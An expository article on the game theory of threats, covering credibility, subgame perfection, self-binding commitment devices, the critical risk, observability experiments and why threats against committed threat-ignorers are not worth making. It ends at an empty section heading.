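# Credible threats, self-binding, and targets that will not respond

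## Threats, warnings and promises

A threat is an attempt to change what someone does by announcing harm if they do otherwise. Threats are studied in game theory, the branch of mathematics that deals with choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Much of the work on them goes back to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in which the American economist Thomas Schelling treated extortion, strikes, price wars and the nuclear stand-off of his day as bargaining problems. He repeatedly found the same difficulty. Carrying out a threat often hurts the person who made it as well as the victim, and once the victim has refused, it can no longer achieve its purpose, so the victim has reason to doubt the threat.

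### The base game

The threatener is the party that makes the threat, and the target is the party whose choice the threatener hopes to change. A game, in the technical sense, consists of players, the moves open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every way the moves can turn out. A payoff is a number that measures how much a player wants an outcome, taking into account everything that player cares about, including money, pride and conscience. A player who can choose between payoffs of 0 and −2 therefore takes the 0.

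In the simplest game of this kind, the threatener moves first and either makes a threat or stays silent. If it makes a threat, the target complies or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either carries out the threat or backs down.

| Outcome | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat; target complies | 5 | −5 |
| Threat; target refuses; threatener does the harm | −2 | −20 |
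| Threat; target refuses; threatener backs down | 0 | 0 |

Such a game can be solved by working backward from the last move. If the target refuses, the threatener gets −2 by carrying out the threat and 0 by backing down, so it backs down. The target can predict this, so it expects to lose 5 by complying and nothing by refusing, and it refuses. The threatener can predict the refusal too, and gets 0 whether or not it makes the threat.

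So the threat achieves nothing, even though the harm is four times as large as the demand. Increasing the harm from −20 to −2,000 would not help, because the reasoning depends on the threatener's own −2.

### Nash equilibrium and subgame perfection

Game theorists have a more general test for what players will do, called Nash equilibrium, but it does not rule out the empty threat. A strategy is a complete plan that fixes what a player would do in every situation that could arise, including situations that never do. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest payoff available against the other player's strategy. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when each is a best response to the other. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, gives the basic reason for caring about equilibrium. Players could not all go on expecting a pattern of play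 that was not an equilibrium, because at least one of them would do better by departing from it.

Suppose the threatener's strategy is "threaten, and do the harm if refused", and the target complies. The threatener gets 5, the most the game offers, and the target loses 5 instead of the 20 it would lose by refusing. Neither can do better by changing its own plan alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But "threaten, and back down if refused", paired with a target that refuses, is also a Nash equilibrium, with 0 for both. Checking for Nash equilibrium therefore doesn't show whether the threat will succeed or prove empty. In the first equilibrium the target never refuses, so the threatener's plan to do the harm does not lower its payoff, even though carrying it out after a refusal would be foolish.

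The German economist Reinhard Selten closed this gap in 1965, in a paper mainly about competition among a few firms. A subgame is what remains of a game from some point onward, when everyone knows what has happened so far. Selten required the players' plans to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. After a refusal, only the threatener has a choice left, and carrying out the threat would give it −2, which is worse than backing down, so the bully's equilibrium fails. In the equilibrium that remains, the target refuses and the threatener would back down, the same result as working backwards.

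Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, renamed this property "subgame perfect" because he had decided that his original word, "perfect", was premature. He kept "perfect" for a stricter condition. He also pointed out that nobody can detect subgame perfection from a table of strategies and payoffs alone, because such a table leaves out the order of moves. Schelling had made a similar complaint without the mathematics, and his influence on Selten is documented. Myerson cites a 1964 remark by Selten that Schelling had raised important questions about how people commit themselves to promises or threats, which the dominant approach to game theory had assumed away. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2005* (2005), written for Schelling's Nobel award, also credits Selten with formalising Schelling's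 ideas about credible threats.

A threat is credible when the target has reason to believe the threatener would carry it out. In the base game, the target has no such reason.

### Threats and warnings

If only one payoff changed, so that doing the harm after a refusal gained the threatener 2 instead of causing it a loss, the threatener would go ahead. The target would foresee this and comply, so there would be no credibility problem. But the threatener would only have told the target something true about the threatener's own interests.

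Schelling suggested the word "warning" for a statement that someone will do what they would want to do anyway if the other side does not comply. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, since he will want to call them if the trespasser stays. A landowner who says he will shoot is presumably making a threat, since he would not want to shoot. A country that announces it will fight if attacked, or a firm that announces it will match a rival's price cut, is also giving a warning. It is reporting its own incentives, and if the report deters the rival, both sides are better off. Nobody wants to carry out a threat of massive retaliation for a small encroachment, ram a car that will not give way, or call a ruinous strike over a few cents an hour when the time comes.

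Schelling did not keep to his own distinction and went on using "threat" for both cases, as most people do. The puzzle concerns threats in the narrow sense, where the threatener announces that it will harm the target unless the target complies, but carrying out the harm would leave the threatener worse off than if it had never raised the matter.

The last clause of that definition matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the threatener has staked its reputation, so that backing down would now cost it 3. After a refusal, −2 beats −3, and it does have an incentive to go through with the harm. Schelling noticed the consequence. If the threatener ties its hands first and speaks afterwards, then by the time it speaks its incentives have changed, and the announcement is in effect a warning. That is right as a description of the moment of speaking. The threatener still ends up at −2, though, when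 by keeping quiet it could have had 0, and it set up the whole arrangement in order to extract the 5. Measured against silence, it is still a threat. (People can disagree about what to measure against, especially when they disagree about what they owe each other.)

A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the threatener more than the target. In the base game, the target compares its own payoffs of −5 and −20. The threatener's loss matters to the target only as evidence about whether the harm will follow. If something else settles that question, the threatener's loss could be −200 and the target would still comply. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, in their 1957 textbook *Games and Decisions*, took a plausible threat to be one that would hurt the target more than the threatener, which Schelling thought was a mistake. His example was a man at breakfast who demands the last slice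 of toast. If the man has truly arranged to have no choice about carrying out his threat, threatening to blow his brains out over your new suit works as well as threatening to throw his scrambled eggs at you. Schelling did allow one exception, for cases where the target might not heed even a firm threat. The threatener then has to consider its own loss from carrying the threat out, and a large loss may deter it from making the threat at all.

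### Deterrence and compellence

A threat may aim to stop the target from doing something or to make it act. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling kept the usual word "deterrence" for the first kind and coined "compellence" for the second. The payoffs can be the same in both cases, but a different party has to move first.

His example is a car parked across a road. The parked driver deters the other driver by sitting there, since the other driver decides whether they collide. The other driver, who wants the road clear, has to drive so fast that he cannot stop and only the parked driver can avert a crash. This is harder to arrange, and it may be impossible if a car takes longer to start than to stop.

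A deterrent threat can stand indefinitely, and the person making it hopes never to carry it out. A demand for action needs a deadline, because without one the target can always put off complying, and the deadline must leave enough time to comply. "Stop where you are" is clearer than "go back", which doesn't specify how far. A trip-wire can threaten destruction out of all proportion to what it protects, because if it works, it is never set off. Forcing a retreat, however, often requires hurting the other side until it gives way, so the threatener must also be able to endure the harm for a while.

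The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows how a government can move from deterrence to compellence. The United States had made verbal threats to deter the Soviet Union from placing weapons in Cuba, but the weapons arrived anyway, and President Kennedy then had to get them out. In Schelling's view, the naval blockade suited this purpose because the Americans could wait once their ships were in position, while the Soviets had to decide whether their freighters would keep sailing.

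A demand for payment, the most natural reading of the base game, is compellence. The target has to act visibly, and it cannot easily pretend afterwards that it was going to pay anyway.

### The promise inside a threat

A promise binds its maker to do something that the other party wants. Schelling argued that people need promises wherever an agreement leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. He mentions that lawyers list the right to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. The right is useful because a firm that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow. A kidnapper who has lost his nerve faces the problem in its worst form. He would like to release his prisoner, and the prisoner would gladly swear never to identify him, but neither can find a way to make the oath believable.

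Someone whose promise succeeds must then keep it, usually at some sacrifice, whereas someone whose threat succeeds need do nothing more, because the target has given in. The forum post *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’* infers from this that someone who has kept four promises has given good evidence that he will keep a fifth, while someone who has made four successful threats has never had to show that he meant any of them. His success is slight evidence that he did, since all four targets evidently believed him, but they may all have been wrong.

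A threat must come with a promise not to do the harm if the target complies. "One more step and I shoot" gives people no reason to stop if they expect to be shot anyway. Myerson (2018) argues in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence* that the deterrent value of a threat is proportional to the probability that the threatener does the harm if the target misbehaves, minus the probability that it does the harm even if the target behaves.

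In the base game, let *q* be the probability of harm after a refusal and *r* the probability of harm after compliance. The target loses 20*q* on average if it refuses and 5 + 20*r* if it complies, so it loses less by complying only if *q* − *r* is greater than 1/4. A target that compares these losses will pay a threatener that punishes only three refusals in ten but never harms a target that has paid. It will not pay a threatener that is certain to punish refusal if it expects to be harmed four times in five even after paying, because 1 − 0.8 is only 0.2.

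Making new demands after a target complies can undermine a threat as much as punishing the target anyway. Suppose refusing once would bring a loss of 20 and end the matter. A target that expects five successive demands for 5 would lose 25 by meeting them all, so it should refuse the first. Myerson observes that people who say appeasement only encourages further demands should not want their own adversaries to believe that appeasing them would have this effect. An adversary that gives in to a threat is appeasing the threatener, and it needs some assurance that the demands will not then grow.

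Making a threat believable tends to undermine the promise to spare a target that complies, and vice versa. A threatener that hates fighting has trouble convincing anyone that it will punish refusal. One that gains 2 from doing the harm, whatever the target has done, will certainly punish refusal, but it will punish compliance too. The target then faces −20 if it refuses and −25 if it complies, so it keeps its money. *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the concluding chapter of a book on coercion, calls this the assurance dilemma: whatever coercers do to make their threats more severe and more believable weakens the assurance that compliance will spare the target. Myerson expects weak countries, other things being equal, to struggle to show resolve, and the strongest to struggle to show restraint.

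The threatener in the base game is in a weak position because nobody believes its threat. Its promise not to hurt a target that pays is more or less credible, because breaking it would lower the threatener's payoff by 2 and bring no benefit.

Suppose the threatener gives up its option to back down before making the threat, and lets the target see that it has done so. (How anyone manages this is a large subject.) Refusing would now certainly leave the target with −20, so the target pays. The threatener collects 5, and no one is harmed beyond the payment. The threatener is better off without the option it would have wanted after a refusal. This is odd, because an extra option can't hurt someone who is choosing alone and has no temptations to guard against, since they can always leave it unused.

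The threatener gains only through the target's reaction. If the target doesn't comply, either because the message never reached it or because it has a settled rule against giving in, the threatener must carry out harm it never wanted to do. It ends with −2 instead of the 0 it would have had by staying silent.

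## How a threatener binds itself

A commitment is an arrangement that removes or penalises some of an agent's own later options so that the agent will do what it said it would. In the base game, the threatener needs to remove the option of backing down for a payoff of 0. Once the target knows that the threatener can no longer back down, it gives up 5 to avoid losing 20.

A threatener can get rid of the 0 by making retreat impossible, attaching a penalty larger than 2 to it, or leaving the decision to an agent or a mechanism. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, groups the methods similarly, into reducing one's freedom of action, changing future payoffs and manipulating risk. The American strategist Daniel Ellsberg gave an older list in a 1959 lecture, *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968): binding oneself irrevocably, putting up forfeits, making the victim unsure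 what it would be rational for the threatener to do, and appearing or being irrational. Self-binding includes this last technique, which changes the threatener itself, as well as methods that change its circumstances.

### How sure the target has to be

A commitment can work without making the threatened harm certain. A target that trusts the threatener to spare it after payment will pay if the chance of harm after a refusal is above 25%. Ellsberg called this threshold the critical risk. It equals the target's loss from complying divided by the threatened harm, here 5/20.

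A threatener with a weak commitment can therefore make up for it by asking for less. If the target thinks there is only a 10% chance of harm, a demand for 5 will fail but a demand for 1 will succeed, since the critical risk for that demand is 5%. The threatener could also increase the harm, which works unless the target is certain the threatener will back down. If the harm is 2,000, one chance in 400 is enough for the demand of 5 to succeed. Schelling thought a threat could be too large only if its size made the target disbelieve it. The threatener has to guess the target's own estimate of the risk, which is why Ellsberg ended by calling successful blackmail an art.

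### Bets

Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, traces Schelling's best-known device, self-binding, to the years he spent on foreign-aid negotiations, first for the Marshall Plan in Europe and then in Washington. Schelling published his essay on bargaining in 1956, a year before his first summer at the RAND Corporation, where he began to apply the idea to military strategy.

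In the essay, a man wants to buy a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows this. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him, because if the seller held out for $19,000 the buyer would still gain by paying. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all. He no longer has to bluff, since he can simply show the seller the bet, and the seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. (A forfeit of $4,000 would have been enough.)

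The third person collects only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, so the seller can offer him a modest sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and he will get nothing. In Schelling's terms, the forfeit is a transfer and not a real cost. Because it only moves money from one person to another, everyone concerned can agree to cancel it if they can negotiate together.

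The problem is just as bad in the base game. Suppose the threatener promises to pay an outsider 3 if it backs down, so that it would lose less by doing the harm. The outsider receives nothing if the threatener does the harm, so it would accept 1 to cancel the arrangement, and the threatener would rather pay 1 than lose 2 by doing the harm. A target that expects them to cancel the arrangement will refuse to pay.

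Schelling's remedies all make it harder to renegotiate the contract that binds the threatener. The threatener can make the contract with an outsider who is hard to reach, or make small bets with so many people that nobody could gather them all. Schelling also imagined firms that would specialise in holding such contracts and whose business would depend on never renegotiating one.

### Reputation

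Reputation can replace the forfeit. If a threatener will face other targets later, and values their opinion of it at more than 2, it will carry out the threat. Schelling's example is an insurance company, which can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private motorist can, because it must consider all its later claims. A union that bargains with many employers has the same advantage over a firm with one plant.

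This works only if the audience can see both what the threatener announced and what it then did. Negotiators who fear the tactic can neutralise it by agreeing to keep the talks secret. Even a public threat may have loopholes. Once the target has refused, both sides would like the threat to lapse, so the target has good reason to help the threatener find a respectable excuse, such as that the offence fell just short of the line or that the original statement meant something else. Schelling advised attaching the threat to visible acts with sharp limits, even arbitrary ones, and leaving as little as possible to judgment. For example, one might punish people for carrying weapons rather than for intending to use them, because intentions can't be seen.

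He also suggested dividing a large threat into small ones. If a donor government threatens to end all aid over any misuse, the recipient may well not believe it, because ending the aid would hurt both countries. If the donor instead makes a small cut for each small misuse, it can bear to carry out the first few cuts, and it has an obvious motive to do so because they serve as lessons to the recipient.

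The audience may even be the target itself. The target would gladly overlook a retreat, but it cannot promise to, because it cannot choose to forget what it has learned. After watching the threatener back down once, it will expect the same next time, whatever it says. A bet is different, because its holder can release the bettor.

### Agents

A buyer does not need a bet if its board of directors has authorised up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. American negotiators are in the same position when Congress has fixed their terms by law and will not reconvene in time to change them. Union leaders sometimes put themselves in this position. Before wage talks in which they expect an offer of $1.60, they stir up the members to insist on $2, until the leaders could not accept much less without losing their jobs.

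The threatener can also hand the decision to an agent with different incentives, someone whose fee or professional standing depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the losses that follow. The threatener still bears the −2 but no longer decides whether to carry out the threat.

The effect of using an agent depends on whether the threatener can still reach it. If the target thinks one telephone call could change the instructions, it will treat the agent as it would have treated the threatener. If no call is possible, the agent can't accept even a sensible compromise. If the threatener has also misjudged what the target can concede, the instructions guarantee a breakdown that neither side wanted.

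### The last clear chance

Two people heading for an accident may lose the power to prevent it at different moments. The legal doctrine of the last clear chance deals with such cases. Schelling used it to describe tactics in which the threatener deliberately gives up its own chance first and leaves the other side to decide whether the disaster happens.

A threatener can bind itself by acting first and leaving the next decision to the other side. A legislature does this to a president when it attaches an unwelcome clause to a bill at the very end of a session. A government department does it by spending its annual budget early in the year so that it will need more money, a manoeuvre the economist Arthur Smithies called "coercive deficiency". A landlord who wants his tenants out has trouble convincing them that he will evict them by force. If he shuts off the utilities, he doesn't have to do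 anything more, and the tenants have to decide how long to stay. A person who visibly carries explosives that any assault would set off is safer from assault than one who controls the detonator, because an attacker might hope that the second person would lose his nerve.

These tactics work only if the target still has a chance to prevent the harm and knows it. A driver who speeds up until he can't stop gains nothing if the other driver is asleep or has lost his brakes.

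A machine that retaliates automatically is the most extreme form of self-binding. If it will do the harm after any refusal and nobody can switch it off, the target can ignore what the threatener would like to do. But the machine will also do the harm in cases the threatener never considered, such as when the demand doesn't arrive or a sensor records payment as refusal. Schelling made a similar point about watchdogs, since a dog that is quick to bite trespassers may also be quick to bite passers-by. Each such mistake hurts the threatener and weakens its promise to spare a target that complies.

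### Threats that leave something to chance

Some harms are so terrible that nobody would believe the threatener would choose them. Saying that one *may* do the harm doesn't help if one will simply decide when the time comes, because everyone can predict the decision. Schelling saw that a threat that one may do harm becomes useful if the threatener does not fully control the outcome. If two people are in a rowing boat and one says, "Row, or I'll tip us both out," the other need not believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, he creates a danger that he can't fully control, and the other person has a reason to row.

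The critical risk determines how much danger is necessary. In the base game, a mechanism with a 26% chance of doing the harm after a refusal works as well on the target as one that is certain to do it. The threatener will prefer the smaller chance if it thinks the threat might fail. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the target will refuse no matter what, and that doing the harm would lower the threatener's payoff by 20 instead of the usual 2. A threat of certain harm then brings the threatener an average of 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 20, or −2.5, so it should make no threat. With a 26% chance of harm, the average is about 1.9. Schelling noted that this calculation divides targets into those who give in to the threat and those who refuse no matter what. If targets differ by degrees in how much they fear the harm, a smaller risk will also persuade fewer of them.

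A threatener may also need to use chance because it can't make the threat without starting to carry it out. Schelling imagined a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver presses the accelerator to the floor and says they will both die in a crash unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe him until he speeds up, but then they might crash before the hitchhiker can obey. So the driver needs a speed that is dangerous enough to frighten the hitchhiker but safe enough for the driver to bear for half a minute. If every speed below sixty were safe and sixty meant certain death, he couldn't make the threat.

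The purest version is a sealed box with a roulette wheel inside. The wheel spins once a day, and on certain numbers the box starts a war that nobody wants. Its owner announces that he cannot stop it until the other side meets his demands. Suppose the box has a 5% chance each day of doing the harm in the base game. If the target believes the owner, it should meet the demands at once, since waiting only adds risk. But if it suspects that he can switch the box off, it may have reason to wait. Waiting a day carries a 5% risk of losing a further 15, an average loss of 0.75, in the hope of saving the 5. The target should therefore hold out if it thinks the chance that the owner will switch the box off that day is above 15%. This is now a war of nerves, and the owner is exposed to the box as well. If both sides hold out for two weeks, the box is more likely than not to have gone off.

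Schelling thought American troops in Europe deterred the Soviet Union in roughly this way. They might not have been able to win a limited war there, but any limited war carried some risk of becoming a general one through panic, false alarms or misunderstanding, and neither government could be sure of preventing that. He described the brink of war as a slope that gets steeper and more slippery, where a person may fall despite his best efforts, rather than as a cliff edge where he can stand and decide whether to jump. A threat of this kind also stays credible when the other side ignores it and nothing happens, because escaping a risk once does not show that there was no risk.

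### Anger and vengefulness

The devices described so far don't change what the threatener wants. A threatener that would want revenge after a refusal may not need any of them. Suppose that the payoffs of the base game count only money and injury, and that the threatener would give up 3 to avoid the humiliation of backing down. After a refusal, it would do the harm and accept the −2. A target that knows this will pay, and the threatener will collect its 5 without any bet, agent or machine.

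Schelling briefly noted that a threatener might pretend to be vengeful, but that the pretence probably comes most easily to people who really are. In his example, a man who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot.

In *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished lasting attitudes towards other people, such as benevolence and malice, from passions such as anger and gratitude, which depend on what the other person has just done. Only passions are a good basis for threats. A malicious threatener runs into the assurance dilemma, because it enjoys hurting the target whether or not the target complies. An angry threatener hurts the target only for refusing, so anger can support both the threat and the accompanying promise not to hurt a target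 that complies.

Robert Frank, another economist, made the fullest case, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), that a disposition to act against one's interests can serve those interests, provided other people can detect it. In one of his examples, Jones owns a $200 leather briefcase that Smith would like to steal. Taking Smith to court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings. If Smith thinks Jones cares only about money, he will expect to get away with stealing it. If he knows that Jones would be indignant enough to spend $300 to recover $200, he will leave the briefcase alone, and Jones will never have to spend anything.

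The argument depends heavily on that proviso. Frank thought that people could detect emotions to some extent, since emotions show in the face, voice and posture in ways that few people can fake at will. But people have a reason to imitate a profitable signal, and someone who could look furious while staying calm would get all the benefits of anger without the drawbacks.

The problem is sharper in evolutionary theory. Suppose targets cannot tell vengeful threateners from calm ones. Both kinds are then paid equally often and collect 5 each time. When a target refuses, the calm ones back down and get 0, while the vengeful ones do the harm and get −2. If even a few targets refuse, the calm threateners do better on average, and their share of the population grows. Once fewer than a quarter of threateners are vengeful, the chance of harm is below the critical risk and targets stop paying. If targets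 can see who is vengeful, they pay the vengeful threateners and refuse the calm ones, and vengefulness spreads.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved general results of this kind in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). In their model, members of a population meet in random pairs to play a game. Their preferences determine how they play, but the material payoffs determine how many descendants they leave. If nobody can observe anybody else's preferences, a stable outcome has to be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, as though the players wanted only those payoffs. If everyone can observe preferences, a stable outcome has to be efficient, which may require behaviour that would make no sense for people who cared only about material payoffs. The results concern symmetric games, in which both players have the same options, so they do not apply directly to a game with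 a threatener and a target, but they do support Frank's proviso. They also show that some inefficient outcomes that are stable when preferences are completely hidden become unstable when there is any chance, however small, of observing them.

### Programs that read each other's code

A computer program can be easier to inspect than a person's temper. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered games in which each player submits a program instead of a move. Each program takes the other's text as input and outputs a move.

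He used the idea to obtain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would defect. The code binds the player who submits it, and the other player can verify this by reading it.

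Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, studied a simpler version in which each player submits a rule that specifies a move for every move the other might make. Two such rules can conflict. If my rule is to go on holiday when you go and stay at home when you stay, and yours is to do the opposite of what I do, no pair of choices satisfies both rules. Bastianello and Ismail assumed that such a conflict gives both players the worst payoff in the game, and proved that, with two players, a combination of moves can be an equilibrium outcome if and only if it gives each player at least as much as that player could guarantee alone.

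In the base game, the threatener can guarantee itself 0 by keeping quiet, and the target can guarantee itself −5 by being ready to pay. The outcome in which the target pays 5 passes the test, and so does the one in which there is no threat and both get 0. Only the outcome in which the threatener does the harm fails. Transparent code therefore makes extortion possible but not inevitable, because it gives both players the same power to bind themselves.

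### What every device needs

The device a threatener uses to bind itself must be irreversible, at least until the target can no longer profit from the threatener changing its mind. It must also be visible to the target, but the evidence may help the target. A government may have to show how a weapon works to prove that it can overcome an enemy's defences, which the enemy can then improve. If a government stations troops in a disputed area to prove that it would fight there, it also reveals where they are.

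The target must also understand the commitment it sees. Schelling imagined a society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A member can win any negotiation with another member by naming his price first and adding those words. The words would mean nothing to a foreigner, so the speaker would bind himself without changing the foreigner's mind.

Finally, the target has to learn of the commitment before it acts or commits itself. Suppose that the people in this society bargain by letter, and that a commitment takes effect when its author signs it. The recipient may do what the letter forbids, or sign an opposing commitment, before the letter arrives. A threatener that binds itself too late to influence the target only guarantees its own payoff of −2.

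### When the target cannot see clearly

Real evidence is rarely perfect. In *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995), the economist Kyle Bagwell argued that even a tiny imperfection could destroy the value of commitment. He studied games in which a leader moves first and a follower receives an almost always accurate signal of that move.

The argument carries over to the base game if binding oneself has a price. Suppose the threatener has to pay 0.1 for a device that binds it, and that the target, when it looks, is mistaken one time in a hundred about whether the device is there. Suppose also that the target is sure the threatener has bought it. If the target looks and sees nothing, it will blame the one-in-a-hundred error and pay anyway. But then the threatener could have saved its 0.1, so the target was wrong to be sure. If neither side randomises, the only equilibrium left is one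 in which the threatener does not buy the device and the target refuses whatever it sees. (If the device were free, the argument would fail, because the threatener would save nothing by leaving it out.)

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that there was no good reason to exclude randomising. In a broad class of these games, they found another equilibrium in which the leader nearly always commits, and the result approaches the one with perfect visibility as errors become rarer. In the example above, the threatener buys the device about 97% of the time. The target always pays if it sees the device, and pays about 98% of the time if it does not. The threatener gets about 4.9, almost exactly what it would get if the target could see perfectly.

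Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, ran an experiment with students at Humboldt University in Berlin to find out which equilibrium people would play. The leader chose between a committing move and a softer one, and the follower either gave way or stood firm. If the leader committed, the leader earned 4.80 marks and the follower 2.40 when the follower gave way, and 1.60 and 0.80 when the follower stood firm. If the leader chose the softer move, the leader earned 6.40 and the follower 3.20 when the follower gave way, and 3.20 and 4.80 when the follower stood firm. A leader who expected the follower to give way regardless therefore had a reason not to commit, because the softer move would earn 6.40 marks instead of 4.80.

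One group of forty students played with accurate signals, another with signals that were wrong 1% of the time, and a third with signals wrong 10% of the time. To make the errors tangible, each leader hid a written choice in an envelope and drew one of a hundred numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. Everyone played five rounds, each against a new opponent. The table shows how many of the twenty leaders chose the committing move.

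| Round | Accurate signals | 1% errors | 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

A 10% error rate discouraged leaders from committing in the first round, as Bagwell's argument would suggest, but they learned to commit as they played. In a further session that Huck and Müller ran with 10% errors, eleven pairs and ten rounds, the number of leaders who committed rose from three in the first round to nine in each of the last three. The followers mostly believed the signal. Across all the games with errors, they saw the signal for the committing move 212 times and gave way in all but 16 cases. Huck and Müller, who had watched the students play, thought the odd decline in the group with accurate signals was probably due to boredom. The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000),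 covers four versions of the game and again finds no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

This is fairly good evidence that small errors don't ruin a commitment in practice, though the groups were small. It is less direct evidence about threats. The follower in the experiment only had to work out which move the leader had already made, while the target of a threat has to believe that the threatener will do harm in the future that the threatener would rather not do.

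### When the strength of the commitment is hidden

A target may see that a threatener has bound itself without knowing how strongly. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) studies this problem in contracts. A principal promises to reward another party for acting first, but may break the promise afterwards. Only the principal knows how tempted she would be to break it.

In Li's main example, the principal is a company that borrows money. If it defaults, a court seizes its assets and gives them to the investor, so a company with more assets has more to lose and can credibly promise more. When investors can see the assets, a company with assets of 0.75 or more, in the model's units, can credibly offer 50% interest and gains 0.25 from the loan. A company with assets of 0.24 can credibly offer only 20% and gains 0.16. Li proved that if investors can't see the assets and some companies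 have only 0.24, every company gains 0.16, including the richest, however rare the poor companies are.

The proof assumes that investors won't attribute an unexpected offer to a company that would lose by making it no matter what investors concluded. Suppose rich and poor companies offer the same interest rate and only the rich ones intend to repay. A rich company could offer a slightly lower rate. It would borrow a little less but also pay less interest, and it would come out ahead if investors trusted it. A company that intends to default gains nothing from a lower rate, because it won't pay the interest, and it would be worse off with a smaller loan. So investors should conclude that the lower offer comes from a company that will repay. Rich companies would therefore abandon the shared rate, and the arrangement that let them do better than the poor ones would collapse.

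This result depends on the cost of keeping a promise, which allows an honest borrower to make an offer that a dishonest one would not copy. A successful threat has no such cost. A bound threatener and a bluffer both collect 5 if the target pays, and the bluffer does better if the target refuses. The bluffer will therefore copy any wording or demand that a bound threatener might choose, so the target can tell them apart only by evidence of the binding.

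When the target cannot tell whether a particular threatener is bound, it has to judge by the share of threateners that are. If more than a quarter are bound to carry out the threat, the target is better off paying, and the hidden commitments of some threateners let the bluffers collect just as much. If less than a quarter are bound, the target refuses. The bluffers then lose nothing, but the threateners that bound themselves must carry out the threat and receive a payoff of −2.

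## Why a threat that will be ignored is not worth making

In the base game, a threatener that binds itself and meets a refusal ends with −2 instead of 0. So if it already knows that the target will refuse, it has no reason to bind itself. The argument needs four premises:

1. The threatener wants the target's compliance and nothing else.
2. The target's choice will not depend on the threat.
3. The threatener knows this before it binds itself.
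4. Being bound to do the harm is costly for the threatener if the target refuses.

If a target will ignore a threat, the threatener does better by leaving it alone, even if the target is weak, can't hit back, and stands to lose ten times as much as the threatener. An empty threat won't work either, because a target that refuses to give in to threats the threatener is bound to carry out will also refuse to give in to ones it isn't.

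In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a world in which the argument holds. Nobody can deceive anyone about their dispositions, and everyone acts purely in their own interest until they choose to change themselves. One person might become a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out his threats even when doing so harms him. He could then enslave the others by threatening to destroy everyone, including himself. The others respond by becoming "threat-ignorers", who ignore every threat even when doing so harms them.

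Parfit argued that a threat-fulfiller would not threaten someone he knew to be a threat-ignorer. He is willing to act against his own interests only in carrying out a threat. When he decides whether to make one, he calculates like anybody else, and he can see that he would be committing himself to a disaster for nothing. (A threatener that binds itself regardless of what it expects the target to do is a harder case.)

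Parfit pointed out that ignoring threats can keep someone from ending up worse off than they would have been if nobody made threats, but it can't make them better off than that. In the base game, a target who ignores threats gets 0 instead of −5.

### Where the premises fail

Some threateners want to do the harm for its own sake. If hurting a target that refuses raises the threatener's payoff by 2, the threatener will do it, and the target loses 20 by refusing. In that case the announcement was a warning, and the target should have given in if that would have ended the matter. Parfit thought that in a world of purely self-interested people, the strong would exploit the weak with warnings, since the strong may lose nothing by hurting people who don't give way. The weak might do better by making their own threats if they had a weapon that could destroy both sides, but they would lose that protection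 if the strong became threat-ignorers.

A threatener may also want to influence onlookers. Suppose that harming one refuser persuades one onlooker to pay 5 instead of refusing. The threatener loses 2 and gains 5, so it should bind itself even though it knows the first target will never pay. A known refuser may even serve this purpose better than a target that would pay, because the threatener can show what happens to refusers only if someone refuses. Schelling saw this motive in threats to resist small local attacks. A government that makes such a threat may gain little from the fight itself, so it points to how carrying out the threat would make its later threats more credible. But harming the refuser serves this purpose only if some onlookers might pay.

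The threatener can also be wrong about the target. In another of Parfit's stories, two men share a desert island. One is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that could blow up the island, and he uses it to make the other man work for him. The slave turns himself into a threat-ignorer, which ends his slavery. Then the bomb's owner briefly forgets this and repeats his usual threat to get a coconut. The other man refuses, and the bomb kills them both.

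Schelling listed more ordinary mistakes. The threatener may misread what the target wants, face one of the few people who don't much mind the harm, or fail to communicate the threat. The target may have already bound itself but failed to tell anyone, or may be unable to comply for a reason the threatener doesn't know about. In the base game, any of these mistakes leaves the threatener at −2 and the target at −20.

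Finally, the harm may cost the threatener almost nothing. A blackmailer who holds an embarrassing letter can send it to a newspaper for the price of a stamp. He gains nothing by threatening a target who is certain to refuse, but he loses almost nothing either, so he will try if he has even a slight hope of payment.

### The break-even rule

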